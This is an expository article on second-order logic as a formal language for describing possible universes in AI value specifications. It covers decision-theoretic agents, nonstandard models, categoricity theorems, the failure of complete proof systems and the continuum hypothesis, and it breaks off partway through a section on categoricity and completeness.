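# Second-order logic for describing possible universes in formal models of AI values

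## What is second-order logic, and why would a model of an AI's values need a language for universes?

Second-order logic is a formal language for reasoning about objects and their properties and relations. It extends first-order logic, the standard formal language of modern mathematics. In first-order logic, the phrases "for all" and "there is" apply only to objects. In second-order logic they also apply to properties, so a statement beginning "for every property of numbers" can be written formally. The German logician Gottlob Frege introduced it in 1879. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), logicians used it widely until the 1930s, when set theory began to take over as a foundation for mathematics. Since the 2000s, a small group of researchers has discussed it as a language in which an artificial agent might describe the universes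 it could be living in, and its designers might specify what it should want.

### An agent as a prior plus a utility function

The idea starts from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A prior assigns a probability to each possibility before any evidence is seen. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) points out that philosophers who justify this rule generally start with an agent's preferences among acts and work back to utilities and probabilities. Formal models of an AI's values start with the utilities and probabilities, because a designer has to specify them.

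Suppose an agent thinks it is in one of two universes. It gives universe A probability 0.75, and pressing a button there leads to a history worth 10. It gives universe B probability 0.25, and pressing the button there leads to a history worth −20. Leaving the button alone is worth 0 in both. Pressing has expected utility 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 2.5, so the agent presses the button. These utilities measure the value of whole histories of a universe, including parts the agent will never see.

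Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) works this picture out in general. Dai treats a universe as a program, and the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine which that program calls. The designer supplies a list of programs and a utility function U on their execution histories E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. For each output Y that it could give, the agent estimates how the programs would run, and it then chooses the Y with the largest value of

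Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩).

The sum runs over the possible combinations of histories, and P_Y is the probability of a combination if the output is Y. Since the programs are fixed, P_Y measures the agent's mathematical uncertainty about what they do. If the agent's preferences about what happens in one program do not depend on what happens in another, they can be represented by a probability for each program and a separate utility for each program's history. The agent can then be described by a prior over universes, which is separate from P_Y, and a utility function on universes.

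The agent's code is finite, so it can list two universes but not all the possible ones, and each universe it considers individually needs a finite description in some language. Programs are one such language, but they describe only universes that a computer could generate. Dai's last example goes beyond these by giving the agent preferences over all mathematical structures, perhaps expressed through sentences of a formal set theory. It draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically.

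A value specification is a formal statement of which universes, or which facts about them, an agent should prefer. No language can single out every structure. The finite sentences over a fixed stock of symbols can be numbered one, two, three and so on, but there are far more structures than whole numbers, so most structures have no sentence that describes them alone. The choice of language therefore determines which universes the agent can tell apart and which differences its values can depend on.

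Dai, a computer engineer, had raised the question of a language for universes in July 2005, when he started the thread *is induction unformalizable?* on the everything-list, a mailing list he ran. That September he was discussing *mathematical reasoning* with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on another list, SL4. Abram Demski, later a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents), joined them in 2009 in the thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. From that year much of the discussion moved to LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Second-order logic came up there in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, and Yudkowsky wrote two long dialogues about it, *Logical Pinpointing* (2012) and *Second-Order Logic: The Controversy* (2013). The academic paper *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and colleagues, 2012) dealt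 with a higher-order logic. In July 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, devoted part of a workshop to the subject, which Demski described in *Progress in Logical Priors* (2013). Later work belongs to agent foundations and includes Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*.

### Structures, theories and models

Logicians describe a possible universe with a structure, which consists of a nonempty domain of objects together with relations and functions on that domain. For example, a toy universe might have three moments, a, b and c, as its objects. It has one relation, Next, which holds from a to b and from b to c. It has one property, Lit, which holds of the moments when a lamp is on, a and b. The name "start" refers to a. These facts determine everything that is true or false about this universe. A structure for real physics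 would be the same sort of thing with a vastly larger domain.

A theory is a set of sentences, or axioms, in a formal language. A model of a theory is a structure in which every sentence of the theory is true. (This sense of "model" is unrelated to AI models such as chatbots.) The one-sentence theory "the lamp is lit at the start" has the toy universe as a model, along with countless other structures, some with two moments and some with infinitely many. Adding axioms can narrow the set of models. For example, one could add that there are exactly three moments, that they form a single chain from the start, and that the lamp is lit at the first two and dark at the last.

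Even that theory has more than one model, because the three moments could be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but its models differ only in their labels. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be matched one to one so that all the relations, functions and names carry over, and a theory is categorical if all its models are isomorphic to one another. A categorical theory that has a model describes exactly one universe, up to relabelling. This is attractive for an agent whose utilities depend on which universe is actual, because a description with two models that differ in utility does not by itself determine the universe's utility.

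### What the quantifiers range over

"For all" (written ∀) and "there is" (written ∃) are quantifiers. In first-order logic they range over the objects in the domain. A first-order sentence about the toy universe is

∀x Lit(x),

or in English, "the lamp is lit at every moment". To find out whether it is true one checks three things, a, b and c, and it fails at c. As a value specification it could hardly be simpler: utility 1 for universes in which the sentence is true, 0 for the rest.

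Second-order quantifiers can also range over properties, where each property is treated as the subset of the domain containing the objects that have it. A domain of three objects has eight subsets: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Two descriptions that apply to the same objects count as one property. For example, "lit" and "followed by another moment" mean different things in English, but in the toy universe both are {a, b}. Quantifiers over two-place relations range over sets of ordered pairs. Three moments form nine ordered pairs, so there are 2⁹ = 512 such sets.

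Here is a second-order sentence, with the capital X standing for a property:

∀X [ ( X(start) ∧ ∀x∀y ( (X(x) ∧ Next(x, y)) → X(y) ) ) → ∀x X(x) ].

In English, any property that the starting moment has, and that always passes from one moment to the next, holds at every moment. We can check this by going through the eight subsets. Four lack a, so they don't meet the condition. Of the other four, {a} and {a, c} don't pass the property from a to b, and {a, b} doesn't pass it from b to c. That leaves {a, b, c}, which contains every moment, so the sentence is true.

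If we remove the link from b to c, the subset {a, b} still contains the start and every moment its members link to, but it doesn't contain c, so the sentence is false. The sentence is true exactly when every moment can be reached from the start in finitely many steps. With only three objects, first-order logic could express the same condition, because we could write out every possible chain. The second-order sentence works however many moments there are. This matters for universes without end, where first-order theories of time allow extra moments that can't be reached from the start in finitely many steps.

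Second-order sentences occur in ordinary English, and Corcoran gives examples in *Second-Order Logic* (2001). If everyone helps all those who help them, then everyone gets help from all those they help. This statement is first-order because "everyone" ranges over people. The same holds for teaching, hindering or ignoring. Generalising to "whatever people may do to one another" makes the statement second-order, because it now quantifies over relations. Corcoran also warns against the common mistake of confusing second-order propositions with propositions about propositions. A proposition is second-order because of its logical form, so one about other propositions need not be second-order.

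### Full and Henkin semantics

Under full semantics, the second-order quantifiers range over every subset of the domain and every relation and function on it. The calculation with eight subsets used this reading. Turner (2018), in *What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?*, describes it as an abundant conception of properties, on which any collection of objects corresponds to a property, even if no one could say what its members have in common. Quantifying over every subset is unproblematic when the domain is finite, but it assumes a great deal when the domain is infinite, and the standard axioms of set theory do not even settle how many subsets an infinite set has.

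Henkin semantics, named after the logician Leon Henkin, restricts the second-order quantifiers to a chosen collection of subsets, relations and functions, which may leave some out. If the collection for the broken toy universe, which has no link from b to c, leaves out {a, b}, seven subsets remain. Theset {a, b} was the only counterexample to the second-order sentence, so the sentence is now true, even though c is still cut off. Turner calls this conception of properties "sparse".

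In practice, logicians prevent such crude omissions by adding comprehension axioms, which require the collection to contain every set that a formula defines. The formula "x is the start, or comes next after the start" defines {a, b}, so the collection must include that subset. On a finite domain, the comprehension axioms restore every subset, since a formula can pick out its members one at a time, and the two readings then agree. With an endless series of moments, the two readings can still differ. There are only as many defining formulas as there are whole numbers, and there are more subsets than that, so a collection can satisfy all the comprehension axioms and still leave out some subsets.

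Adding an axiom to forbid the gaps does not work. The obvious candidate, that for every X there is a Y with the same members, is true on either reading, because X and Y range over the same collection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no second-order sentence is true in exactly the full cases. An agent's axioms could therefore be identical under both readings.

### Proof, consequence and three senses of "complete"

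A sentence is a semantic consequence of a theory if it is true in every model of the theory. This is different from being provable, which means that the sentence has a proof from the theory's axioms. A proof is a finite series of steps, each of which follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. These rules refer only to the shape of the sentences, so a machine can check the proof. To show that a sentence is not a semantic consequence, we can find a structure where the axioms are true and the sentence is false. For example, the lamp in the toy universe is lit at the start but not at every moment, so "the lamp is lit at every moment" does not follow from "the lamp is lit at the start".

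A proof system is sound if everything it proves from a set of axioms is a semantic consequence of them, and complete if it proves every semantic consequence of any set of axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that first-order logic has a sound and complete proof system, and Henkin found one in 1950 for second-order logic under Henkin semantics. Second-order logic under full semantics has no such system.

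Logicians also apply "complete" to theories, with a different meaning. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, either the sentence or its negation is a semantic consequence of the theory. The full description of the toy universe is complete in this sense. Without the axioms about the lamp it is not, since some models then have a dark moment and others do not. Every categorical theory is complete, because all its models are isomorphic and isomorphic structures make the same sentences true. Any given sentence is therefore true in all the models or false in all of them.

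The real line is complete in a third sense, which concerns gaps between numbers. The fractions whose square is less than 2 have upper bounds that are fractions, but no smallest one, because the square root of 2 is not a fraction. The real numbers have no such gaps, since every non-empty set of real numbers that has an upper bound has a least upper bound. This is a statement about all sets of real numbers, so it is most naturally written as a second-order sentence.

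Second-order logic under full semantics has a short categorical theory of the whole numbers. That theory is complete in the sense that every sentence of arithmetic is either true in all its models or false in all of them, but no mechanical proof system can prove all the true ones. An agent whose utility function depends on such a sentence therefore has a definite goal, but may be unable to prove whether a universe it has fully described meets that goal.

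## What can second-order logic say about a universe that first-order logic cannot?

The clearest differences concern universes whose time has no end. Imagine one that contains a single lamp. There is a first moment, 0, and every moment x has a next moment, s(x). The lamp is off at the first moment and keeps its state at each step. Four first-order axioms describe this:

- ∀x s(x) ≠ 0 (no moment leads to the first one)
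- ∀x∀y (s(x) = s(y) → x = y) (different moments have different next moments)
- ¬Lit(0) (the lamp is off at the first moment)
- ∀x (Lit(x) ↔ Lit(s(x))) (the lamp never changes between one moment and the next)

We can prove from the axioms that the lamp is off at 0, s(0), s(s(0)), and any other moment a finite number of steps from the start. But "the lamp is off at every moment", ∀x ¬Lit(x), is not a semantic consequence of the axioms.

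### Extra moments

To see why, add a separate chain of moments, endless in both directions:

…, −2\*, −1\*, 0\*, 1\*, 2\*, …

No finite number of steps from 0 reaches this chain. Suppose the lamp is on at every moment in the chain. The four axioms are still true, since no moment leads to 0, no two moments share a next moment, and the lamp is off at 0 and never changes between one moment and the next. The extra moments are called nonstandard times. In theories that also have an "earlier than" relation, they come after every moment that is a finite number of steps from 0. If an agent's utility is 1 when the lamp is always off and 0 otherwise, these axioms do not determine the utility of the universe they were meant to describe.

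The usual first-order remedy is the induction schema, an infinite list of axioms with one for each first-order formula φ(x):

[ φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(s(x))) ] → ∀x φ(x).

In English, if φ holds at the first moment, and whenever it holds at one moment it also holds at the next, then it holds at every moment. With ¬Lit(x) as φ(x), the schema settles the question about the lamp by implying that it is off at every moment in every model. The schema also rules out loops, as Yudkowsky (2012) shows in *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*. The four axioms alone allow a separate loop of three moments, each of which satisfies x = s(s(s(x))). But 0 does not satisfy this equation, because no moment leads to 0. If x does not satisfy it, neither does s(x), because different moments have different next moments. By induction, no moment satisfies it.

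The schema still allows the extra chain, as long as the lamp is off there too. It could exclude the chain only if some formula held at 0, held at the next moment whenever it held at one, and failed somewhere on the chain. In this simple language, a formula can hold at only finitely many moments or at all but finitely many. A formula that meets the first two conditions holds at infinitely many moments, so it can fail at only finitely many. But if it failed at one moment of the chain, it would also fail at the moment before, and the one before that, without end. A formula that meets the first two conditions therefore can't fail anywhere on the chain.

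Adding symbols for addition and multiplication makes the arrangement of the extra moments more complicated but doesn't remove them. If w is nonstandard, w + w is later than w + 1, w + 2 and so on, so it lies on another chain. The moment halfway to w lies on an earlier chain. Yudkowsky explains that in the countable case, the chains are ordered like the fractions, with another chain between any two. More generally, Corcoran says that no set of true first-order sentences implies the full induction principle, although that principle is our reason for accepting its first-order instances.

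### Compactness and the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems

No other choice of first-order axioms would help. The proof uses compactness, the theorem that if every finite part of a first-order theory has a model, so does the whole theory. Compactness follows from Gödel's completeness theorem. If a theory has no model, then a contradiction is vacuously a semantic consequence of it, so by completeness the contradiction has a proof from the theory's axioms. That proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, so those axioms have no model either.

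Now take any first-order theory that is true in the intended lamp universe. It can even be the set of all true first-order sentences about that universe. Add a new name, c, and infinitely many new axioms:

c ≠ 0, c ≠ s(0), c ≠ s(s(0)), …

Any finite part of the enlarged theory mentions only finitely many moments, so the intended universe is a model of that part if we let c name a later moment. By compactness, the whole theory has a model. The original theory is also true in that model, where c names a nonstandard time, a moment that is not any finite number of steps from the start.

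So a first-order theory can be complete, with every sentence settled, and still not be categorical. Treating numbers as part of a richer theory of real numbers and sets, a response discussed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, doesn't rule out models with nonstandard numbers, because compactness applies to the richer theory too.

First-order theories also cannot fix the size of an infinite universe. A set is countable if we can number its members, possibly without end. Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers are not countable. Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem are credited with two theorems about first-order theories that have a countable vocabulary and an infinite model. The downward theorem guarantees that such a theory has a countable model. We can build one by starting with countably many objects in a larger model. Whenever some object in that model stands in a given relation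 to those already chosen, we add one such object, and we repeat this process. The upward theorem guarantees that the theory also has models of every larger infinite size. Its proof repeats the compactness argument with a huge stock of new names, all for different objects. Every first-order theory of the lamp universe therefore has models with more moments than there are real numbers.

### A machine that halts only at a nonstandard time

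Nonstandard times can also change what is true about a computer. Peano arithmetic is the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers. It has symbols for the next number, addition and multiplication, and an induction schema covering every formula in that language. Suppose a machine goes through every proof in Peano arithmetic, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. A lamp comes on if the machine halts, and then stays on. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the machine never halts and the lamp never comes on.

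Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the machine never halts. "The machine has halted by step t" can be written as a formula of arithmetic, and "the machine never halts" amounts to the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. By the completeness theorem, a sentence that a theory cannot prove is false in some model of that theory, so there is a model of Peano arithmetic in which the machine halts at some time t.

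The time t must be a nonstandard number. It cannot be an ordinary number such as 97, because the first 97 steps are a finite calculation whose result Peano arithmetic can prove, so the result is the same in every model. The model contains an object that satisfies the arithmetical definition of "a proof that 0 = 1", but its length is a nonstandard number, so no one could write it down.

The induction schema determined the first lamp's state because one of the axioms was that the lamp keeps its state. Yudkowsky points out that the step needed here, "if the machine is running at t, it is running at t + 1", is false at a nonstandard time in some models.

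A stronger first-order theory can prove that this particular machine runs forever. Yudkowsky's *Second-Order Logic: The Controversy*, which uses the example in an argument about physical time, notes that first-order set theory does this by proving Peano arithmetic consistent. But we can build another machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, it has a model in which that machine halts at a nonstandard time. The same problem arises for any stronger consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list.

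### Second-order induction and Dedekind's theorem

Second-order logic replaces the infinite schema with one axiom, which is the second-order sentence about the three-moment universe rewritten with 0 and s:

∀X [ ( X(0) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → X(s(x))) ) → ∀x X(x) ].

Under full semantics, one of the sets that X ranges over contains only 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on. This set contains the first moment and the next moment after each of its members. By the axiom it contains every moment, so there is no extra chain.

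The compactness argument now fails. If we add the name c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ s(0) and so on, every finite part of the theory still has a model, but the whole theory has none. *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (Väänänen, 2026) gives essentially this theory as an example of one with a model under Henkin semantics but none under full semantics.

Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that the induction axiom and the two axioms about s form a categorical theory. His main tool was the chain, which Joyce (2005) explains in *Notes on Richard Dedekind's Was sind und was sollen die Zahlen?* A set is a chain for a given function if it contains the function's value for each of its members. The chain generated by a set A is the intersection of all the chains that contain A, so the chain generated by the first moment contains exactly the moments a finite number of steps from it. Väänänen outlines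 a short proof of Dedekind's theorem that applies the same idea to pairs.

Let M and M′ be the sets of moments in two models, with first moments 0 and 0′ and next-moment functions s and s′. Consider every relation between M and M′ that pairs 0 with 0′ and pairs s(x) with s′(y) whenever it pairs x with y. At least one exists, since the relation that pairs every element of M with every element of M′ meets both conditions. Let R be the intersection of these relations. R also meets both conditions, so it is the smallest relation that does. We can show in three steps that R is an isomorphism.

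1. Every moment in M has a partner. The moment 0 has one, and if x has partner y, then s(x) has partner s′(y). By the induction axiom, every moment has a partner.
2. No moment in M has two partners. Suppose R paired 0 with some b other than 0′. Nothing leads to 0, so neither condition requires that pair. We could delete it and get a smaller relation, which is impossible. Next, suppose x has exactly one partner, y, but s(x) has a partner b other than s′(y). Only x leads to s(x), so the only partner the conditions require for s(x) is s′(y). We could again delete the unwanted pair, which is impossible. By the induction axiom, every moment has exactly one partner.
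3. The same argument with M and M′ exchanged shows that every moment in M′ has exactly one partner.

So R matches the two sets of moments one to one. It pairs the first moments with each other, and whenever it pairs two moments, it also pairs the moments that come next. The lamp's states match as well, because by induction the lamp is off at every moment in both models. The second-order theory of the lamp universe is therefore categorical.

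The theory needs no symbols for addition or multiplication. As *Logical Pinpointing* explains, a second-order sentence can quantify over relations that behave like addition, and only one relation does. The language can therefore express the statement that the contradiction-searching machine never halts. The theory has only one model, up to relabelling, and the statement is true in it, so the statement is a semantic consequence of the theory. Much more complicated universes also have categorical descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can add any finite number of computable functions and relations to the whole numbers and still describe the result with one second-order sentence. This covers a lamp that is on at exactly the prime-numbered moments, or any other pattern that a computer could generate.

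### Finiteness, reachability and continuous space

A second-order sentence can also be true in exactly the finite universes:

∀F [ ∀x∀y (F(x) = F(y) → x = y) → ∀y∃x F(x) = y ].

In English, any function that takes different objects to different objects has every object as a value. On three objects such a function can only shuffle them. On an endless series of moments, s is a counterexample, because 0 is not one of its values. (The proof that the sentence fails in every infinite domain uses the axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory.)

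No first-order theory has exactly the finite universes as its models. If one did, we could add to it the sentences "there are at least two objects", "there are at least three objects" and so on. Every finite part of the enlarged theory would have a model, so by compactness the enlarged theory would have a model too, and that model would be infinite. It would also be a model of the original theory, which by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems would then have models of every infinite size.

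First-order logic has the same difficulty expressing a goal such as "the lamp is on at only finitely many moments". Given a relation "earlier than", the first-order sentence "there is a moment after which the lamp stays off" is equivalent to this goal in ordinary time. But in some models of the first-order theory, the last lit moment is nonstandard, and the lamp is on at infinitely many moments before it.

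Second-order logic can similarly define reachability in any universe made of linked places. A place is reachable from a starting place if it belongs to every set that contains the starting place and all the places its members link to. First-order logic can express "reachable in at most five steps", or any other fixed number, but not "reachable in some finite number of steps". Suppose the places form a single endless line and each has two neighbours. By the upward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, any first-order theory of this universe has a model with uncountably many places. Only countably many of them can be a finite number of steps from a given place, so some places in the model have no path between them.

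For continuous space, the second-order axiom is the least-upper-bound property of the real numbers. Together with the usual axioms for addition, multiplication and order, it gives a categorical theory of the real line. The first step of the proof is to show that no number is larger than all the whole numbers. If one were, the whole numbers would have a least upper bound b. Then b − 1 would not be an upper bound, so some whole number n would be greater than b − 1, and n + 1 would be greater than b, a contradiction. It follows that there is a fraction between any two numbers, so each number is determined by the set of fractions below it. We can then match two models by pairing the numbers that have the same fractions below them, and the least-upper-bound axiom ensures that every number in either model has a partner.

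The downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that any first-order theory of the real line also has a countable model, which must have gaps. One example contains only the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. These numbers satisfy the same first-order sentences about addition, multiplication and order as the full set of real numbers, but they don't include π. The compactness theorem gives models with extra numbers called infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

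### Zermelo's theorem about set theory

Dai's example of an agent with preferences over all mathematical structures requires a broader theory than one of time or space, and set theory is the obvious candidate. Ernst Zermelo published a second-order version in 1930. Under its separation axiom, the members of a set that have any given property also form a set. Under its replacement axiom, the results of applying any function to the members of a set form a set. The usual first-order version has an infinite schema in place of each axiom, covering only the properties and functions that formulas define.

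Set theorists picture the universe of sets as a series of stages. The first stage is empty, each new stage contains all the subsets of the stage before, and the series continues beyond all the finite stages. Zermelo proved that any two models of his second-order theory have the same stages, except that one may have more. In *Structure and Categoricity*, Button and Walsh (2015) describe the two series as agreeing "as far as they go".

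Hamkins and Solberg (2020) sketch the proof in *Categorical large cardinals and the tension between categoricity and set-theoretic reflection*. The second-order axioms ensure that a model contains every subset of each of its sets, so models can differ only in height. The height must be an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. An extra axiom can fix the height. Adding "there are no inaccessible cardinals" makes the theory describe only the shortest such universe, if there is one. Adding "there is exactly one inaccessible cardinal" instead makes it describe only the next shortest.

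The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The ordinary axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. But it concerns early stages that, by Zermelo's theorem, all full models of the second-order theory share, so these models must all agree on whether it is true, as *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) notes.

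Models of the first-order theory can differ in size as well as height. If the theory is consistent, it has a countable model, even though it proves that uncountable sets exist. This is known as Skolem's paradox. A set is uncountable in that model only because the model lacks a function that pairs the set's members one-to-one with the natural numbers.

### Third-order logic and beyond

Third-order logic adds quantifiers over properties of properties, or sets of sets. Jaakko Hintikka in 1955 and Richard Montague in 1963 showed how to translate third-order and higher logics into second-order logic by enlarging the universe. For a universe with three moments, we add one object for each of its eight subsets, and a relation that holds between a moment and a subset's object when the moment is in that subset. A second-order sentence can require that every set of moments has exactly one such object.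 Quantifiers over sets of moments then become first-order quantifiers over the eight added objects. A third-order quantifier, which ranges over the 2⁸ = 256 collections of those sets, becomes a second-order quantifier over sets of added objects. The method also works for infinite universes and can be repeated for higher orders.

Yudkowsky concludes that if third-order axioms characterise a structure, some second-order axioms characterise the same structure. This is true only if the second-order axioms can describe a larger universe, in which sets of the original objects are also objects. Suppose a lamp is on at moment n exactly when n is the code number of a true second-order sentence of arithmetic. Third-order logic can define truth for second-order sentences, so it can describe this lamp. A second-order sentence about the moments and the lamp alone cannot single out the same pattern. If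 it could, second-order arithmetic could define its own truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. A second-order description does exist once sets of moments are also objects, and in this sense second-order logic has the power of the higher orders.

### Universes without a description

Second-order logic still cannot describe most universes, even among those with only one lamp and ordinary time. Suppose the lamp can switch on and off in any pattern. We can number the second-order sentences that each describe exactly one pattern. In another possible pattern, the lamp is on at moment n exactly when it is off at moment n in the nth described pattern. This pattern differs from every pattern on the list, so no second-order sentence describes it. The English description relies on the notion of a sentence describing a pattern, which the language cannot define for all its own sentences. The same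 argument shows that no countable list contains every pattern, so uncountably many patterns have no description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that amounts to a lamp that is on at moment n exactly when n is the code number of a second-order sentence that is about a single relation and is true in every structure.

An infinite theory can fix any pattern of the lamp's states by combining second-order induction with a separate axiom for the state at each moment. But an agent with finite code can use an infinite list of axioms only if a program generates it. For other structures, even an infinite theory may not be enough. Rudolf Carnap once proposed that the set of all second-order sentences true in a structure determines it up to isomorphism. This can't hold for all structures as large as the real line, because there are too few such sets. For countable structures with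 a finite vocabulary, Miklós Ajtai showed in 1979 that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute Carnap's claim.

A categorical theory also does not determine which universe is actual. If we replace ¬Lit(0) with Lit(0), the theory is still categorical, but the lamp is always on. Nor does second-order logic guarantee that any universe has endless time, because its own axioms are true in a structure with a single object. *Logical Pinpointing* therefore distinguishes picking out a mathematical structure with axioms from referring to physical things through the chains of cause and effect that connect us to them. To judge which of the two lamp universes it lives in, an agent needs a prior over the two descriptions and some evidence about the lamp.

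## What does second-order logic cost in provability?

The second-order theory of the whole numbers has one model, up to relabelling, so it settles every question of arithmetic. No computer program can answer all of these questions, so second-order logic under full semantics has no complete proof system.

### Why no complete proof system exists

Let A be the conjunction of the second-order axioms for the whole numbers: the two axioms about s, the induction axiom, and the usual equations defining addition and multiplication. A is a single sentence, because one induction axiom replaces the infinite schema. Let S be any first-order sentence of arithmetic, such as "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". A sentence is valid if it is true in every structure. Then

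S is true of the whole numbers exactly when A → S is valid.

To see this, suppose S is true of the whole numbers. In any structure where A is false, A → S is true. Any structure where A is true is isomorphic to the whole numbers, so S is true there, and so is A → S. Conversely, if A → S is valid, it is true of the whole numbers. A is also true of them, so S is too.

Now suppose that second-order logic had a sound and complete proof system. We could use it to decide any question of arithmetic:

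1. A machine lists all the proofs, one after another.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a sentence of the form A → S, the machine prints S. Everything it prints is true, because the system is sound. It eventually prints every truth of arithmetic, because the system is complete.
3. To decide a particular S, we wait until the machine prints either S or its negation. One of them is true, so the wait ends.

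Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no such machine exists, since no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods. Tarski's theorem gives the same result, because it shows that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic, and any set of numbers that a program can list has a formula of arithmetic that defines it.

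As Väänänen recounts, Gödel noticed this conflict in his 1929 thesis. He pointed out that if some problem about the real numbers were unsolvable from their axioms, the axioms would have two non-isomorphic models, but any two models of these axioms can be proved isomorphic. Gödel left the passage out of the published version. In 1930 he announced at a meeting in Königsberg that second-order logic has no complete axiomatisation.

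For any sound proof system that includes the standard second-order axioms and whose proofs a computer can check, we can also find a valid sentence that the system cannot prove. We use a machine like the one that searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction, but this one searches for a contradiction derived from A in the given system. The machine never halts, because the system is sound and A has a model. The sentence A → "the machine never halts" is therefore valid, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove it.

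The equivalence between truth and validity doesn't help us find out whether S is true if we have to check A → S in every model of A, because that includes checking whether S is true in the whole numbers, which was the original question. Väänänen (2025), in *Model theory of second order logic*, replies that in normal cases we can derive the implication from the axioms of second-order logic. This is right about most of the arithmetic that mathematicians use, but the equivalence gives us no method for sentences that the axioms don't settle.

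### How far validity lies beyond computation

A program can list the valid first-order sentences by listing proofs, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is valid. Second-order validity is much further from being computable.

The equivalence above also holds when S is a second-order sentence, because isomorphic structures satisfy the same second-order sentences. If some second-order formula of arithmetic were true of exactly the code numbers of valid second-order sentences, we could define second-order truth about the whole numbers by applying that formula to the code number of A → S. Tarski's theorem rules this out, so second-order validity is not definable in second-order arithmetic. Similar arguments show that it is not definable in third-order arithmetic or any higher finite order. Even a machine that had the answer to every question of first-order arithmetic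 could not list the valid second-order sentences.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leslie Tharp showed in 1973 that the set of valid second-order sentences is Π₂-complete in set theory. Being Π₂ means that "this sentence is valid" is equivalent to a statement of the form "for every set x there is a set y such that …", where any further quantifiers range only over the members of sets already mentioned. Being complete means that a program can translate any question of this form about a whole number into a question about second-order validity. Second-order validity depends on the entire universe of sets, whereas a search through finite proofs is enough to confirm that a first-order sentence is valid.

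Some restricted forms of second-order logic are much easier to decide. Monadic second-order logic allows quantifiers over sets of objects but not over relations or functions. Richard Büchi proved in 1962 that a program can decide whether any monadic second-order sentence about the whole numbers is true, if the only other vocabulary is "next". This language can describe a lamp on an endless series of moments, with sentences such as "the lamp is on infinitely often" or "the lamp is on at every second moment". Büchi's method translates each sentence into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the lamp's states one at a time and accepts or rejects the whole endless sequence. The method fails once the language includes both addition and multiplication, because numbers can then code pairs of numbers. A set can therefore stand in for a relation, which makes the monadic language as hard to decide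 as full second-order logic.

### The continuum hypothesis as a question of validity

Sentences that one proof system cannot prove may still be provable in a stronger system that mathematicians accept. In other cases, accepted mathematics gives no answer. The best-known example involves the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets.

Second-order logic can compare the sizes of two sets, because they have the same size when some function pairs off their members. Florio and Incurvati (2019), in *Metalogic and the Overgeneration Argument*, use this to define three infinite sizes in purely logical vocabulary:

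- X is countably infinite if X is infinite and every infinite subset of X has the same size as X.
- X has size ℵ₁, the next infinite size, if X is infinite but not countably infinite, and every subset of X is finite, countably infinite or the same size as X.
- X has the size of the continuum if it has as many members as a countably infinite set has subsets. Second-order logic cannot quantify over sets of subsets, but it can use a relation that matches each member of X with a different subset and leaves no subset out.

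The sentence CH2 is then

∀X ( X has size ℵ₁ ↔ X has the size of the continuum ).

In a finite or countable domain, no X has either size, so CH2 is true. If the continuum hypothesis is true, the two sizes are the same, so CH2 is also true in every larger domain. If the continuum hypothesis is false, the continuum is larger than ℵ₁, and CH2 is false in a domain of ℵ₁ objects. CH2 is therefore valid exactly when the continuum hypothesis is true.

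A companion sentence, NCH2, is valid exactly when the continuum hypothesis is false:

∀X ( X has size ℵ₁ → X does not have the size of the continuum ).

NCH2 is not the negation of CH2. As Turner notes, both sentences are true in countable domains.

If the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value, one of these two sentences is valid. If ZFC, the standard first-order axiom system for set theory, is consistent, it does not determine which. The usual large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist, do not determine it either. Whether a second-order sentence has a model can therefore differ between models of set theory, even when one extends the other. This does not happen with first-order sentences, because a first-order sentence has a model exactly when no contradiction is provable from it.

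### When do axioms that settle everything describe one universe?

Set theory also affects what second-order axioms describe. Every categorical theory is complete, meaning it settles every sentence in its language. Someone describing a universe would benefit if the converse also held, because any list of second-order axioms that settled every second-order sentence about the universe would then describe only that universe, up to relabelling.

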